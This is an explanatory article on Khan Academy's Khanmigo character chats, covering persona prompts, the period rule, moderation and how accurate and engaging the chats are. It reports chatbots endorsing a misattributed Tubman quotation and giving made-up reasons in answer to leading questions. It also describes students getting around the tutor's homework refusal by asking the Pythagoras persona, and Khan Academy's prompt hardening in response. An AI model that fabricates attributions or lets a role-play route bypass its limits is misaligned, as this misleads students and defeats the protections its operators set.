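# Khanmigo's Historical and Literary Character Chats and the Debate over AI Impersonation

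## What the character chats are and how they work

Khanmigo is an AI tutor and teaching assistant launched in March 2023 by Khan Academy, an American nonprofit that publishes videos, articles and practice exercises for school subjects. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Students use Khanmigo mostly for help with mathematics, but it also has two activities for written conversations, one with historical figures and the other with literary characters. In both, the model answers in the first person as the chosen figure, such as George Washington or Hamlet.

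Khan defends the character chats as a way to reach students who would never read a biography. The chats drew wide criticism in July 2023, after the Washington Post published an "interview" with Khanmigo's Harriet Tubman. Some critics disputed the simulation's accuracy, and others objected to using software to impersonate a real person at all.

### How a model comes to play a part

The technique behind the chats predates them by a few months. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, described its beginnings in AI for Education's webinar *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*. In 2022 the heads of OpenAI showed her and Khan an unreleased model, which turned out to be GPT-4, answering questions from the Advanced Placement biology exam. The two were impressed, but they wanted a tool that would lead students to answers instead of supplying them. OpenAI's people then wrote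 about three sentences telling the model that it was a Socratic tutor, that the user was a student, and that it should help without giving the answer away. The model immediately began to behave more like a tutor, though it made many errors.

Such written instructions are called a prompt, and Khan Academy builds every Khanmigo activity from prompts, as DiCerbo explained in *Prompt Engineering a Lesson Plan* (2023). She included an early prompt for planning lessons. It tells the model that it is an experienced mathematics and science educator, who the user is, what to ask (one question at a time), and what a finished lesson must contain. A persona prompt instead tells the model that it is, for example, Cleopatra. The student does not see these instructions. Each time the student sends a line, the software gives the model the instructions and the conversation so far, and the model generates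 a plausible next turn, which nobody at Khan Academy has written in advance. Because the model's training text includes a great deal by and about famous people, its answer sounds something like Cleopatra.

Khan Academy's marketing has caused a little confusion about how Khanmigo works. In *Using AI for Conversations*, Dickson calls it an "Expert System" because hundreds of educators contribute to it. In computer science, the term normally means a program that reasons from facts and rules that specialists have entered by hand. GPT-4 does not work that way, even if Khan Academy also trained it on its own learning content, as Bidarian reported for CNN in *Meet Khan Academy's chatbot tutor*.

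The same mechanism explains why a persona needs limits. In an interview for *Chatbots That Impersonate Famous Figures* (Klein, 2023), Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared these models to improvising actors. An actor at Colonial Williamsburg, the living-history museum in Virginia, will deflect a question about the day the aliens landed while staying in character, but a model, Littman said, tends to play along and add that everyone had to put down the butter churns. Khan Academy writes limits into the prompt too, but the model processes them as more text and may not act on them. DiCerbo found that the longer and more detailed a prompt became, the more likely the model was to ignore parts of it. In the early months her colleagues typed rules in capital letters, and Khan once told the model that the fate of the world depended on its not giving the answer, which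 helped. Newer models follow instructions better, but a rule in a persona prompt still only makes a kind of reply less likely. Narmeen Makhani of the Educational Testing Service warned in Klein's article that a determined user can talk a persona out of its rules.

### The cast, and an ordinary conversation

Students in the 2023 pilot apparently had to pick a character from a list that Khan Academy provided, according to AVID Open Access' *Khanmigo as an AI Personal Tutor and Assistant*. Bidarian called the historical figures on the list "handpicked". Khanmigo differs in this from Character.AI, a commercial platform that lets users, including schoolchildren, build their own personas.

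The list is still broad. Bidarian mentions the historical figures Washington, Cleopatra and Martin Luther King Jr. and the literary characters Winnie-the-Pooh and Hamlet. The Washington Post, which 21Ninety quotes, described dozens of historical figures, including Abigail Adams, Genghis Khan, Montezuma and Winston Churchill. AVID Open Access tried Eeyore, and DiCerbo showed CNN a chat with Dorothy from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. All the characters use the same format, even though Churchill left extensive writings and Genghis Khan left almost none.

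Users can also ask Khanmigo to play characters that are not on the menu. In *Brave New Words* (2024), Khan's book on AI in education, a student asks it to become the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which granted citizenship to formerly enslaved people and promised equal protection of the laws. Speaking as the amendment, Khanmigo describes its birth after the Civil War, the opposition in Congress and the fight over ratification, and remarks that "being fought over was a challenging experience". Khan says users can ask for the Declaration of Independence, the Civil War or a famous battlefield as well.

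The best example of an ordinary chat with a person is the exchange with Rembrandt that Khan prints in the book's section "Conversing with History". The simulated painter introduces himself as a humble artist of the Dutch Golden Age and asks about the student's questions and interests in art. When the student asks what made him become a painter, he replies that his passion grew gradually, not from a single moment. He says he studied Latin, attended a painting school in Leiden, had a supportive family, and learned from Jacob van Swanenburg and Pieter Lastman. He then asks whether the student has ever painted or drawn, and what subjects. When the student says portraits, the simulation responds enthusiastically, mentions the portraits Rembrandt made of his family, friends, patrons and himself, and advises the student to observe a sitter's features closely. It then asks what the student finds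 hard or rewarding in portraits and which artists the student admires, and ends by reminding the student, "I am but an AI simulation of Rembrandt, here to converse with you."

The student types twelve words in the whole exchange, while the simulation writes several paragraphs. It asks the student a question at or near the end of every turn, so by the third turn the conversation has moved from Rembrandt's life to the student's own drawing. Characters throughout the published chats ask questions this way, as the Socratic tutor of 2022 did. In an example that DiCerbo gave and Klein reported, Khanmigo's Jay Gatsby says the green light at the end of Daisy Buchanan's dock symbolizes his longing and the American dream, then asks the student about a dream "just out of reach". The Einstein character Bidarian chatted with asked what sparked her curiosity.

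The factual content of the Rembrandt chat is limited to a town and two teachers' names, and much of the rest would suit almost any painter. In Khan's example, the reminder appears only at the end of the third reply. However, *Khanmigo*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, describes the reminders in the historical chats as frequent.

### The period rule

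Khan Academy gave historical characters a guardrail of their own, telling the model that they should engage only on issues for which the original figure would have had context. It added the rule because users in early testing kept trying to draw the characters into present-day arguments. One user asked the simulated Thomas Jefferson what he thought of gay marriage. In *Brave New Words*, Khan argues that this question has no right answer because it could refer to two different Jeffersons. Khan guesses that the question would have taken the real Jefferson, in the late eighteenth century, far outside his comfort zone, but a Jefferson brought to the present and given time to absorb its norms might think differently. The historical record doesn't show which Jefferson the student means or what the second would believe.

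The simulated Washington states this period rule in his greeting, offering to answer questions "as long as they pertain to my time and context". Under the same rule, the simulated Einstein declined to comment when Bidarian asked whether Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* portrays him accurately. In the Tubman interview, the chatbot declined to answer questions about critical race theory and about putting her face on the $20 bill.

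The rule limits what a character will discuss but does much less to fix the point in time from which the character speaks. Asked about slavery, Khanmigo's Washington says that "upon my death" he made provision in his will to free the people he owned, and the Jefferson whom Bidarian questioned gives the number he enslaved "throughout my lifetime". Both describe their lives as already over, as a biographer would. Khan Academy's own suggestions for students also encourage this hindsight. Dickson proposes asking figures which misconceptions about them they would like to address and how their actions "have shaped the world today", and a figure who knew only his own century could not answer the second question. Khan wanted the rule to keep the model from inventing opinions for which no evidence could exist. It does this for gay marriage, but not for topics from the figure's own period on which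 the figure's view is unknown.

The characters are also instructed on how to handle disputes from their own lifetimes. Khan writes that his team took care to make the simulations acknowledge legitimate debate in an even-handed and sensitive way, and he gives Washington's reply on slavery as his example.

### Supervision, and Pythagoras's homework

Other safeguards cover all of Khanmigo. DiCerbo told AI for Education's audience that a moderation system, separate from the character, scores every exchange for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Khan Academy sets the score that triggers an alert. That threshold is hard to set for history, because staff want to know when a student is talking about guns, unless the student is writing about the weapons of the Second World War. When the system flags a user under 18, it emails a parent or teacher, who judges whether the conversation should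 be happening. Khan Academy's support team reviews the flags each morning and also reads a random sample of unflagged conversations to check for anything the system missed.

Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* says that children learn, when they get access, that their parents and any teachers or school administrators they have can see their chat history. The same page says that Khanmigo caps each person's daily use because its replies grow repetitive or drift away from education in long sessions. According to an older version of Khan Academy's *Can I assign Khanmigo Activities to my students?*, a teacher who assigns an activity writes the title and instructions, and afterwards opens the student's transcript from the score report. Khanmigo does not grade the conversation. The moderation categories that DiCerbo listed do not include historical error, so a teacher will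 find out that a character has misled a student only by reading the transcript and knowing the subject.

When Khanmigo's tutor would not do their mathematics homework, some students opened the historical chats and asked Pythagoras to do it. The instruction to refuse was in the tutor's prompt, and solving a problem about triangles was in character for Pythagoras. Others tried to get their exercises solved in an activity for writing stories. Khan Academy responded with what DiCerbo called prompt hardening, rewriting the prompts across the whole site to make the model resist solving homework in any role.

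### From the 2023 pilot to the 2026 redesign

The chats were part of Khanmigo from its pilot, which Bidarian says began with around 800 educators and students. More than 8,000 were due to test it in the school year that began in autumn 2023, and over 10,000 other people had paid for access with a donation, which AVID Open Access put at $20 a month. That November, THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023) reported 28,000 students and teachers in more than 30 school districts, and a cut in the yearly district price from $60 to $35 a student. DiCerbo wrote in *Why Khan Academy's Khanmigo is a promising new tool* that over 221,000 people had used Khanmigo by the end of the 2023–24 school year, and McGraw Prize's *Sal Khan* more recently put the number at nearly one million students. These totals cover every use of Khanmigo, and it is unclear how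 many people ever opened a character chat. DiCerbo listed the literary chat among the features that learners used frequently, but not the historical chat, which has attracted nearly all the public argument.

Weiss's *Khanmigo Features for Teachers* (August 2024) listed both chats as open to adults, parents with children, and partner districts (school districts with a Khan Academy contract). The underlying model has since changed. DiCerbo said in the webinar that Khan Academy was choosing among several OpenAI models by task, and Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* reports that a new diagram feature uses Google's Gemini. The 2023 transcripts therefore may not reflect how a character would answer now.

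It is uncertain whether students in classrooms can still open a character chat. According to *Built in the Open* (2026), Khan Academy decided in January 2025 to rebuild its site and Khanmigo from the ground up, having concluded that tutoring belongs inside the practice exercises and not in a separate chat that students must remember to open. American classrooms began moving to the new version in late June 2026. That month, Khan Academy's *What types of content can I assign to my students?* still listed both character chats among the activities that teachers in partner districts could assign. Khan Academy announced in *Khanmigo update* that it had retired a related activity, "Craft a Story", but its guides to the redesign include no such notice for the chats. The student guide does not list them among the removed features, and the administrator guide confirms that partner districts keep assignable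 Khanmigo activities but does not specify which.

However, the August 2026 version of Khan Academy's page on assigning activities names neither chat. This is weak evidence that the chats are gone from classrooms, because the page also lists tools that teachers would not assign to students, such as a rubric generator and a writer of report-card comments. Khan Academy's public documents do not show whether classrooms still have the chats. Learners who are not in a class on the site keep the older version, so they may still have the chats even if schools do not.

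## How accurate the characters are

People who argue over the accuracy of Khanmigo's characters often mean different things by the word. Some ask whether a character's statements are true, others whether the real person ever made them. A historian may care more about whether the opinions are plausible for that person, or whether the voice resembles the one in the surviving letters. Under the period rule, a character should also know only what the person could have known. A character can easily meet one of these standards and miss another. For example, a simulated Jefferson might correctly state how many people he enslaved but use phrasing that no eighteenth-century Virginian would have used.

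Most of the evidence comes from a few conversations that journalists and reviewers had in 2023 and 2024. The fullest is Gillian Brockell's interview with a simulated Harriet Tubman, published in the Washington Post on July 16, 2023. Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1849, returned to lead others out, and worked for the Union army as a scout and spy during the Civil War. Khan reprints much of the interview in *Brave New Words* and calls Brockell something of an expert on Tubman. She could therefore press the simulation harder than most students would.

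### Facts, and what a true answer leaves out

Brockell asked what the Combahee River raid of 1863 was like and whether Tubman had been scared. The simulation's reply described the raid as a daring military operation that freed over 700 people, and Tubman as the first woman to lead an armed expedition in the war. According to the reply, her faith and her commitment to freedom had helped her overcome "any fear I might have felt".

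The facts in the reply hold up fairly well. Historians usually put the number freed at around 750. Many accounts say Tubman led the raid, although Colonel James Montgomery commanded the troops and she guided them with intelligence she and her scouts had gathered. But Brockell had asked about an experience and received something close to an encyclopedia entry. The real Tubman did describe the day, in details the reply leaves out. She remembered people running for the boats with whatever they could carry, including a woman with a pot of steaming rice on her head. She also remembered two pigs that the rescuers named after the Confederate leaders Beauregard and Jefferson Davis. Brockell complained, in a passage that 21Ninety quotes, that the chatbot could hardly get beyond "the superficial things most of us learned about her in high school".

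Other published chats are also mostly right on simple facts. The Rembrandt character, for example, correctly says he studied with van Swanenburg and Lastman. When Bidarian tested the characters for CNN in 2023, Jefferson told her that his views on slavery were "fraught with contradiction" and that he had owned over 600 people, which matches the figure Bidarian gives. The plain errors she caught were in arithmetic. Khanmigo's mathematics tutor three times rejected her answer to 10,332 divided by 4, then gave the same number as the correct answer. She reported no such errors from the characters, but theirs would be harder to catch because checking Jefferson's claims takes a historian's knowledge.

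The simulated Washington's answer on slavery, which Khan gives as an example of even-handedness, is true but can mislead. The character says that he grappled with being a slave owner throughout his life, and that he made provision in his will to "free all the slaves I owned". The will, which Washington signed in July 1799, does provide for that, but it freed only one man, William Lee, at once and delayed freedom for the others until the death of Washington's wife, Martha. (Martha freed them early, at the start of 1801.) The provision also covered only the people Washington owned, who were fewer than half of the 317 people enslaved at Mount Vernon in 1799. The largest group belonged to the estate of Martha's first husband, so neither of the Washingtons could legally free them, and they passed to her grandchildren. A student could easily conclude from the reply that everyone enslaved at Mount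 Vernon went free.

The Washington character's claim that he grappled with slavery all his life is weaker. Washington's recorded doubts about slavery date mostly from the Revolution onwards, and as president he tried to recover Ona Judge, an enslaved woman who had escaped from his household in Philadelphia. Common Sense Media's reviewers noticed the same tendency when they asked about figures with controversial pasts, and said the results leaned towards a "more positive, cleansed presentation". The format probably contributes to this, because the reply is short, Khan Academy tells the model to keep an encouraging tone, and the figure is describing himself.

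### A quotation Tubman never said

Brockell then tested the Tubman character with a misattributed quotation that circulates widely online, in which Tubman says that she freed a thousand slaves and could have freed a thousand more if only they had known they were slaves. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check reports that the line is not hers, citing a 2008 article in a Syracuse University magazine. The confusion began that year, when the feminist writer Robin Morgan updated her essay "Goodbye to All That" during the Democratic presidential primaries. The number is also wrong, since historians estimate that Tubman brought about 70 people out of Maryland.

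Brockell asked the simulation whether she had said the line. It answered, "Yes, that quote is often attributed to me," and added that the exact wording might vary. It then explained the sentiment, saying that many enslaved people were not aware of the true extent of their oppression and that it was difficult to help those who did not recognize the need for change.

Khan interprets the answer generously, arguing that the simulation did not completely claim that Tubman said the words, only that people attribute them to her, which is true. He concedes that it failed to mention the lack of any historical record, but he calls this a limitation of the technology rather than an outright hallucination.

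That reading fits only the first sentence, and it requires ignoring the "Yes," which answered Brockell's question about whether Tubman had said this. The remark about exact wording implies that Tubman said something similar and that later writers recorded it in different versions. The simulation then drops the question of attribution and defends the idea as a lesson from her own experience, in which some people were hard to help because they did not see what was being done to them. There is no evidence that Tubman thought this, and attributing it to her is ugly because it blames enslaved people for their own captivity. If a hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact, the explanation of the quotation is a better example than the quotation itself.

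Other chatbots have also given false answers to leading questions. A month before Brockell's interview, Klein (2023) questioned a simulated Barack Obama on another platform for *We Asked an Obama Chatbot About the President's Education Record*. She had covered his school policies for Education Week through both of his terms. When she asked why he had opposed the Every Student Succeeds Act, a law he had willingly signed in 2015, the bot gave reasons. When she asked whether he had vetoed it, the bot said that Congress had the votes to override him, so he had compromised and signed. Littman told Klein that a model with little to draw on for a character's answer will make one up from what other people said, and in this case those people were Obama's critics.

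### Opinions that nobody recorded

The exchange on reparations for slavery is the hardest to judge. The simulation first told Brockell that the concept "was not widely discussed during my lifetime", but that Tubman had believed in supporting formerly enslaved people, including by advocating for land redistribution and education. Brockell objected that Tubman had lived for 48 years after slavery ended, and that people certainly talked about making amends in those years. She asked about "40 acres and a mule", the promise of land to freed families that grew out of a Union general's order in January 1865. The simulation replied that she was correct, called the policy a form of reparations, and said in Tubman's voice that resources such as land were essential.

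Its original statement about the period was therefore misleading, and the user corrected it. A student who had not yet studied Reconstruction would have been left with the misleading version.

Khan presents the exchange as an example of the period rule working. He says the simulation avoided the modern notion of reparations and discussed more tangible ideas on which the historical Tubman "had a clear point of view". Neither he nor the simulation cited a speech or letter showing what she thought about land. It is well documented that she nursed freed people, raised money for them, and later founded a home for the elderly in Auburn, New York. One could reasonably guess from this work that she would have welcomed land for freed families, but the simulation presented her advocacy for it as historical fact.

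Common Sense Media calls the historical characters' responses "speculations at best" and warns that they feel like accurate first-person reflections. "Speculations" is a fair description of the characters' opinions, but not of factual statements such as the name of Rembrandt's teacher. The reviewers give the example of asking the Jefferson character whether he was racist. He replied that "by today's standards, my views would indeed be considered racist", and the reviewers objected that students might take this as evidence of the real man's character.

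A better objection is that nobody needs to speculate in this case, because Jefferson published his views. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* he suggested that Black people were inferior to white people in body and mind. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a Black astronomer and almanac maker, wrote to him to challenge such ideas. The appeal to today's standards leaves the impression that only later generations objected.

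More recent research suggests that a persona prompt fixes a character's identity much more firmly than its outlook. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, with detailed prompts to play historical people and typical figures of past eras. The model always answered in character when asked for its name, birthplace and era. The researchers also asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second AI model rated each answer from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). The average was 59, which rose to about 87 after further training on 300 sample answers for each persona. Even then, the personas stood by the false beliefs of their time in only 14% of cases when the researchers replied that many experts disagreed. The ratings measure how much an answer sounds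 like the character, not whether a historian would accept it, and Khanmigo uses different models and prompts. But the result fits the published transcripts, in which the name and biography are reliable and the opinions tend to be those of a pleasant modern assistant.

### How Tubman spoke

Khan writes that Brockell found the simulated Tubman's language a bit stilted. 21Ninety reports that Brockell was also relieved to find it modern and conversational, presumably because she had feared something worse. Khan writes that the people who build such characters face a dilemma, because Tubman may have spoken in ways that readers today would take for bad grammar, and a simulation that imitated her speech could come across as parody.

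Nobody knows exactly how Tubman spoke. She never learned to read or write, so all her recorded words passed through other people. Her first biographer, Sarah Bradford, a white author who interviewed her for a book published in 1869, spelled out much of her speech in a heavy dialect, and historians doubt that Tubman sounded like this. The account of the pot of rice and the pigs also comes from Bradford, which is some reason to be cautious about its wording. Journalists wrote her speech in dialect too. Black Enterprise's *Rare 1892 Portrait Found Of Harriet Tubman At Age 70* describes a magazine article of that year written in "plantation dialect", a racist convention of the time. A model that learned Tubman's voice from the sources would learn it largely from these writers. Plain modern English is the better choice, but students should know that it doesn't show how she talked.

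That excuse does not apply to Washington, who left thousands of letters. Khan says that the simulation speaks in Washington's voice and style, but its line "This is a complex issue, indeed" could come from any chatbot. Washington greets the student as "my dear fellow" and the Dutch painter Rembrandt opens with "my dear friend", but otherwise the two sound much alike. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes the same problem in a role-playing museum chatbot, which answered a question about pirates in a serious, didactic tone and kept steering the conversation back to the history of its artefact.

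### Knowledge from the wrong century

The period rule worked on overtly modern topics in both journalists' tests. The simulated Tubman refused with versions of one formula, which invited questions about her life instead. Such refusals keep the characters from making things up, but they can also waste a good question. When Bidarian asked about the film *Oppenheimer*, the simulated Einstein could have discussed Oppenheimer himself, whom Einstein knew from the institute in Princeton that Oppenheimer directed.

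The rule does less to keep hindsight out of the answers. The Jefferson character compares himself with today's standards, and the Tubman character knows what people often attribute to her. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) compares modern language models to a time traveller who knows too much, because a model asked to play a historical person brings in knowledge from later periods.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, measured how often AI models playing historical characters show knowledge of things from after the character's time. They had six models play characters from five cultural regions and asked the historical ones about modern things in two ways. A direct question might ask whether Shakespeare knows what a smartphone is. An indirect question assumed that he does, for example by asking what he does when his smartphone battery dies, and offered five answers,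 of which the correct one was to decline. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, denied knowing the thing but still answered the indirect question in 65% of cases. The much newer GPT-5.5 did so in 4.5%.

The improvement did not extend to questions about particular people and characters. A model playing Shakespeare should decline to say who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, to play chess, since Shakespeare could not have heard of her. GPT-5.5 denied knowing the person and then answered anyway on 87.8% of such questions, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues conclude that the models usually recognise what a character could not know but fail to withhold the answer. Their test used multiple-choice questions and none of Khan Academy's prompts. It also left out characters associated with violence or politically sensitive matters, the ones people argue about most in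 Khanmigo.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian propose a more radical solution, training a model on texts from the chosen period. This leaves far less later knowledge to leak into its answers, but it also preserves the period's prejudices about empire and gender. They think those prejudices should remain, and they regard modern safety filters as a form of historical revisionism. A company that sells to school districts could hardly let twelve-year-olds chat with a Jefferson who voiced such prejudices. Some of the inaccuracy in Khanmigo's characters is therefore deliberate, or at least a consequence of making them suitable for children.

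### Improvement and public vetting

Khan does not claim that the simulations are perfect. He told Brockell that Khanmigo was not a fact-checking tool, and he suspects that an expert who questioned an actor playing George Washington at Colonial Williamsburg would find similar limits. He adds that the AI version will improve and that anyone can vet it.

The first part of this is plausible. The models have improved greatly since 2023, and the smartphone results show a gain in one relevant skill. But the accuracy work that Khan Academy has publicly described concerns mathematics. When it tests a change to Khanmigo, it tracks the rate of mathematical errors, among other measures, and a specialized system checks calculations. DiCerbo also spoke of accuracy in mathematics when LA School Report asked her how the company had responded to critics. Khan wrote in 2026 that the models had become far better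 at mathematics but were still not good at generating content on the fly that meets curriculum standards, and that they work far better alongside material written by human experts. He was not discussing the characters, but their replies are also generated on the fly. According to Best of AI's *We 'interviewed' Harriet Tubman using AI. She wouldn't bite on CRT* (2023), a summary of Brockell's article, Khan apparently expected in 2023 that Khanmigo would weigh its sources better and show them to users within about six months. The Common Sense Media review of August 2024 mentions no such citations.

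Vetting by anyone on the planet is an exaggeration to begin with, since Khan Academy restricts who can use Khanmigo. The students who do get in may be the least inclined to check. Common Sense Media points out that people come to Khan Academy to learn and trust its library of lessons, and that Khanmigo sits inside the same site, which makes them less likely to realise that they should verify its answers, however many reminders they see. Its reviewers still rated the product's overall risk as low. (Khan Academy distributes Common Sense Media's material, but the reviewers say that such partnerships do not influence their ratings.)

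The accuracy of the characters is hard to check because every conversation is different. Brockell's transcript proves that Khanmigo could endorse a false quotation in July 2023, but not how often it would have done so or whether it would today. A good answer on the second try would prove just as little. To find out, someone would have to put the same questions to many characters many times, include false premises and invented quotations, have historians grade the replies, and repeat the test whenever Khan Academy changed the model or the prompt. Neither Khan Academy nor anyone else seems to have published a systematic accuracy test of the character chats. Users can mark a reply with a thumbs-down, which Khan Academy's staff review, but a student who believes a false answer has no reason to do so.

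Historians would not agree on every grade either. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which describes a chatbot built for a civil rights archive in South Carolina, notes that the idea of a single "ground truth" is foreign to professional historians, who expect to go back to the documents. The chatbot combines a language model with a set of answers that experts have written or reviewed and tied to sources, so those answers can be checked once and relied on afterwards. Humy.ai, a company that sells historical characters to schools, advertises in *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* that its characters copy their quotations from real documents and link to the page. This design would probably have caught the claim about the thousand slaves. It would help less with Washington's will, where the quotation would be genuine but the omission would remain. Students would also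 have to open the links, and *Lighthouse* cites earlier research in which citations made people trust a chatbot more even when the citations were random.

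## Whether the chats draw students into history and literature

Khan thinks a character can be useful without being right about everything. "We can't let the perfect be the enemy of the good," he writes in *Brave New Words*, after discussing Brockell's interview. He says history feels "dead" to most students, and that millions will never read a dense biography. He argues that a conversation can engage them in a way that textbooks and films can't, and he hopes some will then want to go deeper. In his view, nobody loses, because a student who wants to read the biography still can. He does ask for reasonable guardrails, including some that help users understand the simulation's limits.

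Some people on social media said they would rather read a well-researched biography of Tubman than chat with a simulation of her. Khan responded that this was great, and that such people probably didn't need the simulation. Brockell partly agreed with him, writing that the idea sounded "much more fun than the filmstrips" she had sat through in the 1990s.

Khan cites no evidence that students find history dead or avoid biographies, but both claims are believable. In the 2022–23 school year, only 14% of American 13-year-olds surveyed by the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal testing programme, said they read for fun almost every day, down from 27% in 2012.

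Few teachers assign a dense biography, though, so it is an odd comparison for the chats. In a school, a chat is more likely to replace a textbook chapter, a short document, a video or a class discussion. Khan writes that before Khanmigo, he would have had students learn the basics of history from Khan Academy's lessons and spend most of their class time on debates and simulations, such as a mock Congress. He says these lessons are hard to plan, and that keeping every student involved is even harder. Now, he writes, a student can do each of those activities with the AI. He suggests, for example, that teachers assign a debate with Khanmigo about the atomic bombing of Japan as homework. A student who does this may miss an argument with classmates who have opinions of their own. Khan is right that the chats don't take away anyone's books, but they do use time that students could spend on other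 work.

### Asking Gatsby about the green light

Khan's best-known example of an engaged student comes from literature. In his 2023 TED talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, he described Saanvi, a student in India who attends an online high school that Khan Academy runs with Arizona State University. While writing a report on F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*, she wondered why Jay Gatsby keeps looking at a green light. She found plenty of commentary on the symbolism online, but none of it resonated with her, so she asked Khanmigo's Gatsby. He called this a "splendid choice, old sport" and introduced himself as "the enigmatic millionaire". According to Video Highlight's summary, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, he told her that the light symbolizes his dreams and desires.

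Saanvi was already curious before she opened the chat. She was reading the novel, had a report to write, and had looked for an answer elsewhere, whereas Khan's argument is about students who would never have got that far. The chat may well have deepened her interest, but it probably told her little that the web had not, since the idea that the light stands for Gatsby's dreams is one of the most common interpretations of the book. If the idea meant more to her coming from Gatsby, that supports Khan's view that conversation engages people, but she is only one student, and he chose her as an example.

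Jacobs, in *What does the green light on the dock mean?*, quotes the full answer from DiCerbo's Gatsby chat, in which the light stands for Gatsby's longing for Daisy and for "the American dream in the pursuit of wealth, status, and happiness". The phrase "American dream" does not appear in the novel. Gatsby mentions the light only once, when he tells Daisy that she always has a green light burning all night at the end of her dock, and he never says what it means. The narrator, Nick Carraway, guesses that the light lost its enormous significance for Gatsby once Daisy was standing next to him, and on the last page he connects it with a future that keeps receding.

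The longing for Daisy therefore has good support in the text. The American dream is a reasonable interpretation, but it comes from critics and teachers, and Khanmigo presents it as Gatsby's own account of himself. (It also has him call the student "sport", where Fitzgerald's Gatsby says "old sport".)

### Checking a character against the book

A student needs only a copy of the novel to check that answer. Gatsby has no life outside the book, so everything he did and said is in the text. If a simulated Gatsby mentioned a brother, a student could search the text and find none. The surviving record of a real person covers only a small part of their life and is scattered across archives. To show that Tubman never made the remark about a thousand slaves, a researcher has to look for it in many places and explain where it came from.

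Historical and fictional characters also differ when there is no evidence of what they thought. Tubman presumably had an opinion about land for freed families, even if nobody wrote it down, and a simulation can get it wrong. If the novel gives no hint of what Gatsby thought about something, the simulation has no fact to get wrong. Readers will still disagree about what the green light means, but they can argue from the same text, and much of the purpose of an English class is to have that kind of argument.

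This check only helps a student who has read the book or is willing to open it. Another student could copy Gatsby's explanation into an essay. Khan Academy designed Khanmigo's mathematics tutor to withhold answers, but its Gatsby answers in one sentence a question that a teacher might set for an essay. Some evidence from mathematics suggests that this difference matters. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

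One way around the problem is to use the character before the reading. Pam Amendola, a high school English teacher in Georgia whom Jacobs mentions, doesn't want tools that give students answers. She suggests that a simulated Arthur Miller, or a character from his play *The Crucible*, could explain life in Puritan Massachusetts to students who are about to read it. This would give nothing away, but it would also make it harder for students to check what the character tells them. John Proctor and Abigail Williams were real people, but Miller made Abigail 17, when she was about 11, and invented their affair, so a student who checked a simulated Abigail against the play could still be wrong about Salem.

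### Two classroom reports

Journalists have described teachers using historical chatbots, though with products other than Khanmigo. In September 2023 GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, visited an 11th-grade world history class at Cristo Rey Boston High School, where the teacher, Andre Wangard, was using Character.AI for the second year. His students enjoyed asking chatbot versions of Genghis Khan and Confucius about Asia's economic systems. One student, Fatima Koumbassa, said the lesson was more engaging because she was leading the questioning, and that she never thought she was talking to the real person.

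This is good evidence that a chat can hold a class's attention, at least for a lesson. But Koumbassa also said that the students got "a better answer than what the textbooks would give you". Character.AI warned on its website that its characters make things up, and a model has very little source material on Genghis Khan's views on trade. She may have preferred the answer because it addressed her question directly, which doesn't make it more accurate. Wangard, who was more careful, found the characters usually correct about their own lives and achievements, and thought teachers should use them only to introduce key figures.

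Klein (2025) described a more structured use in *Can AI Make History Class More Fun for Students?* Heather Brown, who teaches at an elementary school in Illinois, hated history as a child and did not want her students to feel the same way. Her students research a historical figure, then dress up and present that person's life in a pretend wax museum. Brown used Magic School AI, a platform for educators, to build chatbots that help students choose a figure and then let them talk to it. Brown said students "still have to do the research," and the chatbot ends by suggesting further research questions and outside sources.

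Brown's assignment gives students a reason to study the subject further, because they have to present what they find. Without it, they might stop when the chat ends. Klein tried the Agatha Christie chatbot herself after hearing Brown present at a conference. Her article does not report how much the students learned. Neither Klein nor GBH compared a class that used the chatbot with one that did the same work without it.

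### Primary sources and the filter

Some educators worry about what the chats might replace. Young (2024), in *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?*, spoke to two people who disagree about this. Lynn Rogoff, a producer and professor, made *Bird Woman*, an animated film about Sacagawea, the Shoshone woman who travelled with the explorers Lewis and Clark. Viewers can question a simulated Sacagawea. Jared Ten Brink, a member of the Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi and a doctoral student in education at the University of Michigan, wants high school students to read journals and other primary sources, "not engaging through the filter of a chatbot". Rogoff replied that the Lewis and Clark journals are not easy to read, and that students whose imagination is captured may go on to explore the history. Khan makes the same argument about the biography.

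Sacagawea left no writing, so we know her mostly through the journals of the men on the expedition. In July 1805 Lewis wrote that she showed no sorrow when she recalled her capture as a girl. He believed she would be content anywhere if she had enough to eat and a few trinkets to wear. The following January he recorded that she had insisted on going to see the ocean and a stranded whale, because she had come a long way and thought it hard to be refused. A student who reads both entries can see that Lewis may have misjudged her, and can wonder what else he missed. A chatbot that draws on the same journals answers in the first person, as if Sacagawea had told her own story, and the student may never learn that the account comes from the men.

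Teachers can get around this by having students check the chat. A class could ask Khanmigo's Washington about slavery, read the provisions in his will for the people he enslaved, and then list what the character left out. A printed transcript might work better than a live chat, since everyone would have the same text and the teacher could find the problems in advance.

This is a good answer to Ten Brink, because the students do read the document. It supports Khan's argument less, since they read it because the teacher told them to, not because the chat made them curious. It also depends on a teacher who knows the sources well enough to choose the right one, and that teacher could probably have made an interesting lesson from the will alone.

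### How much students use Khanmigo

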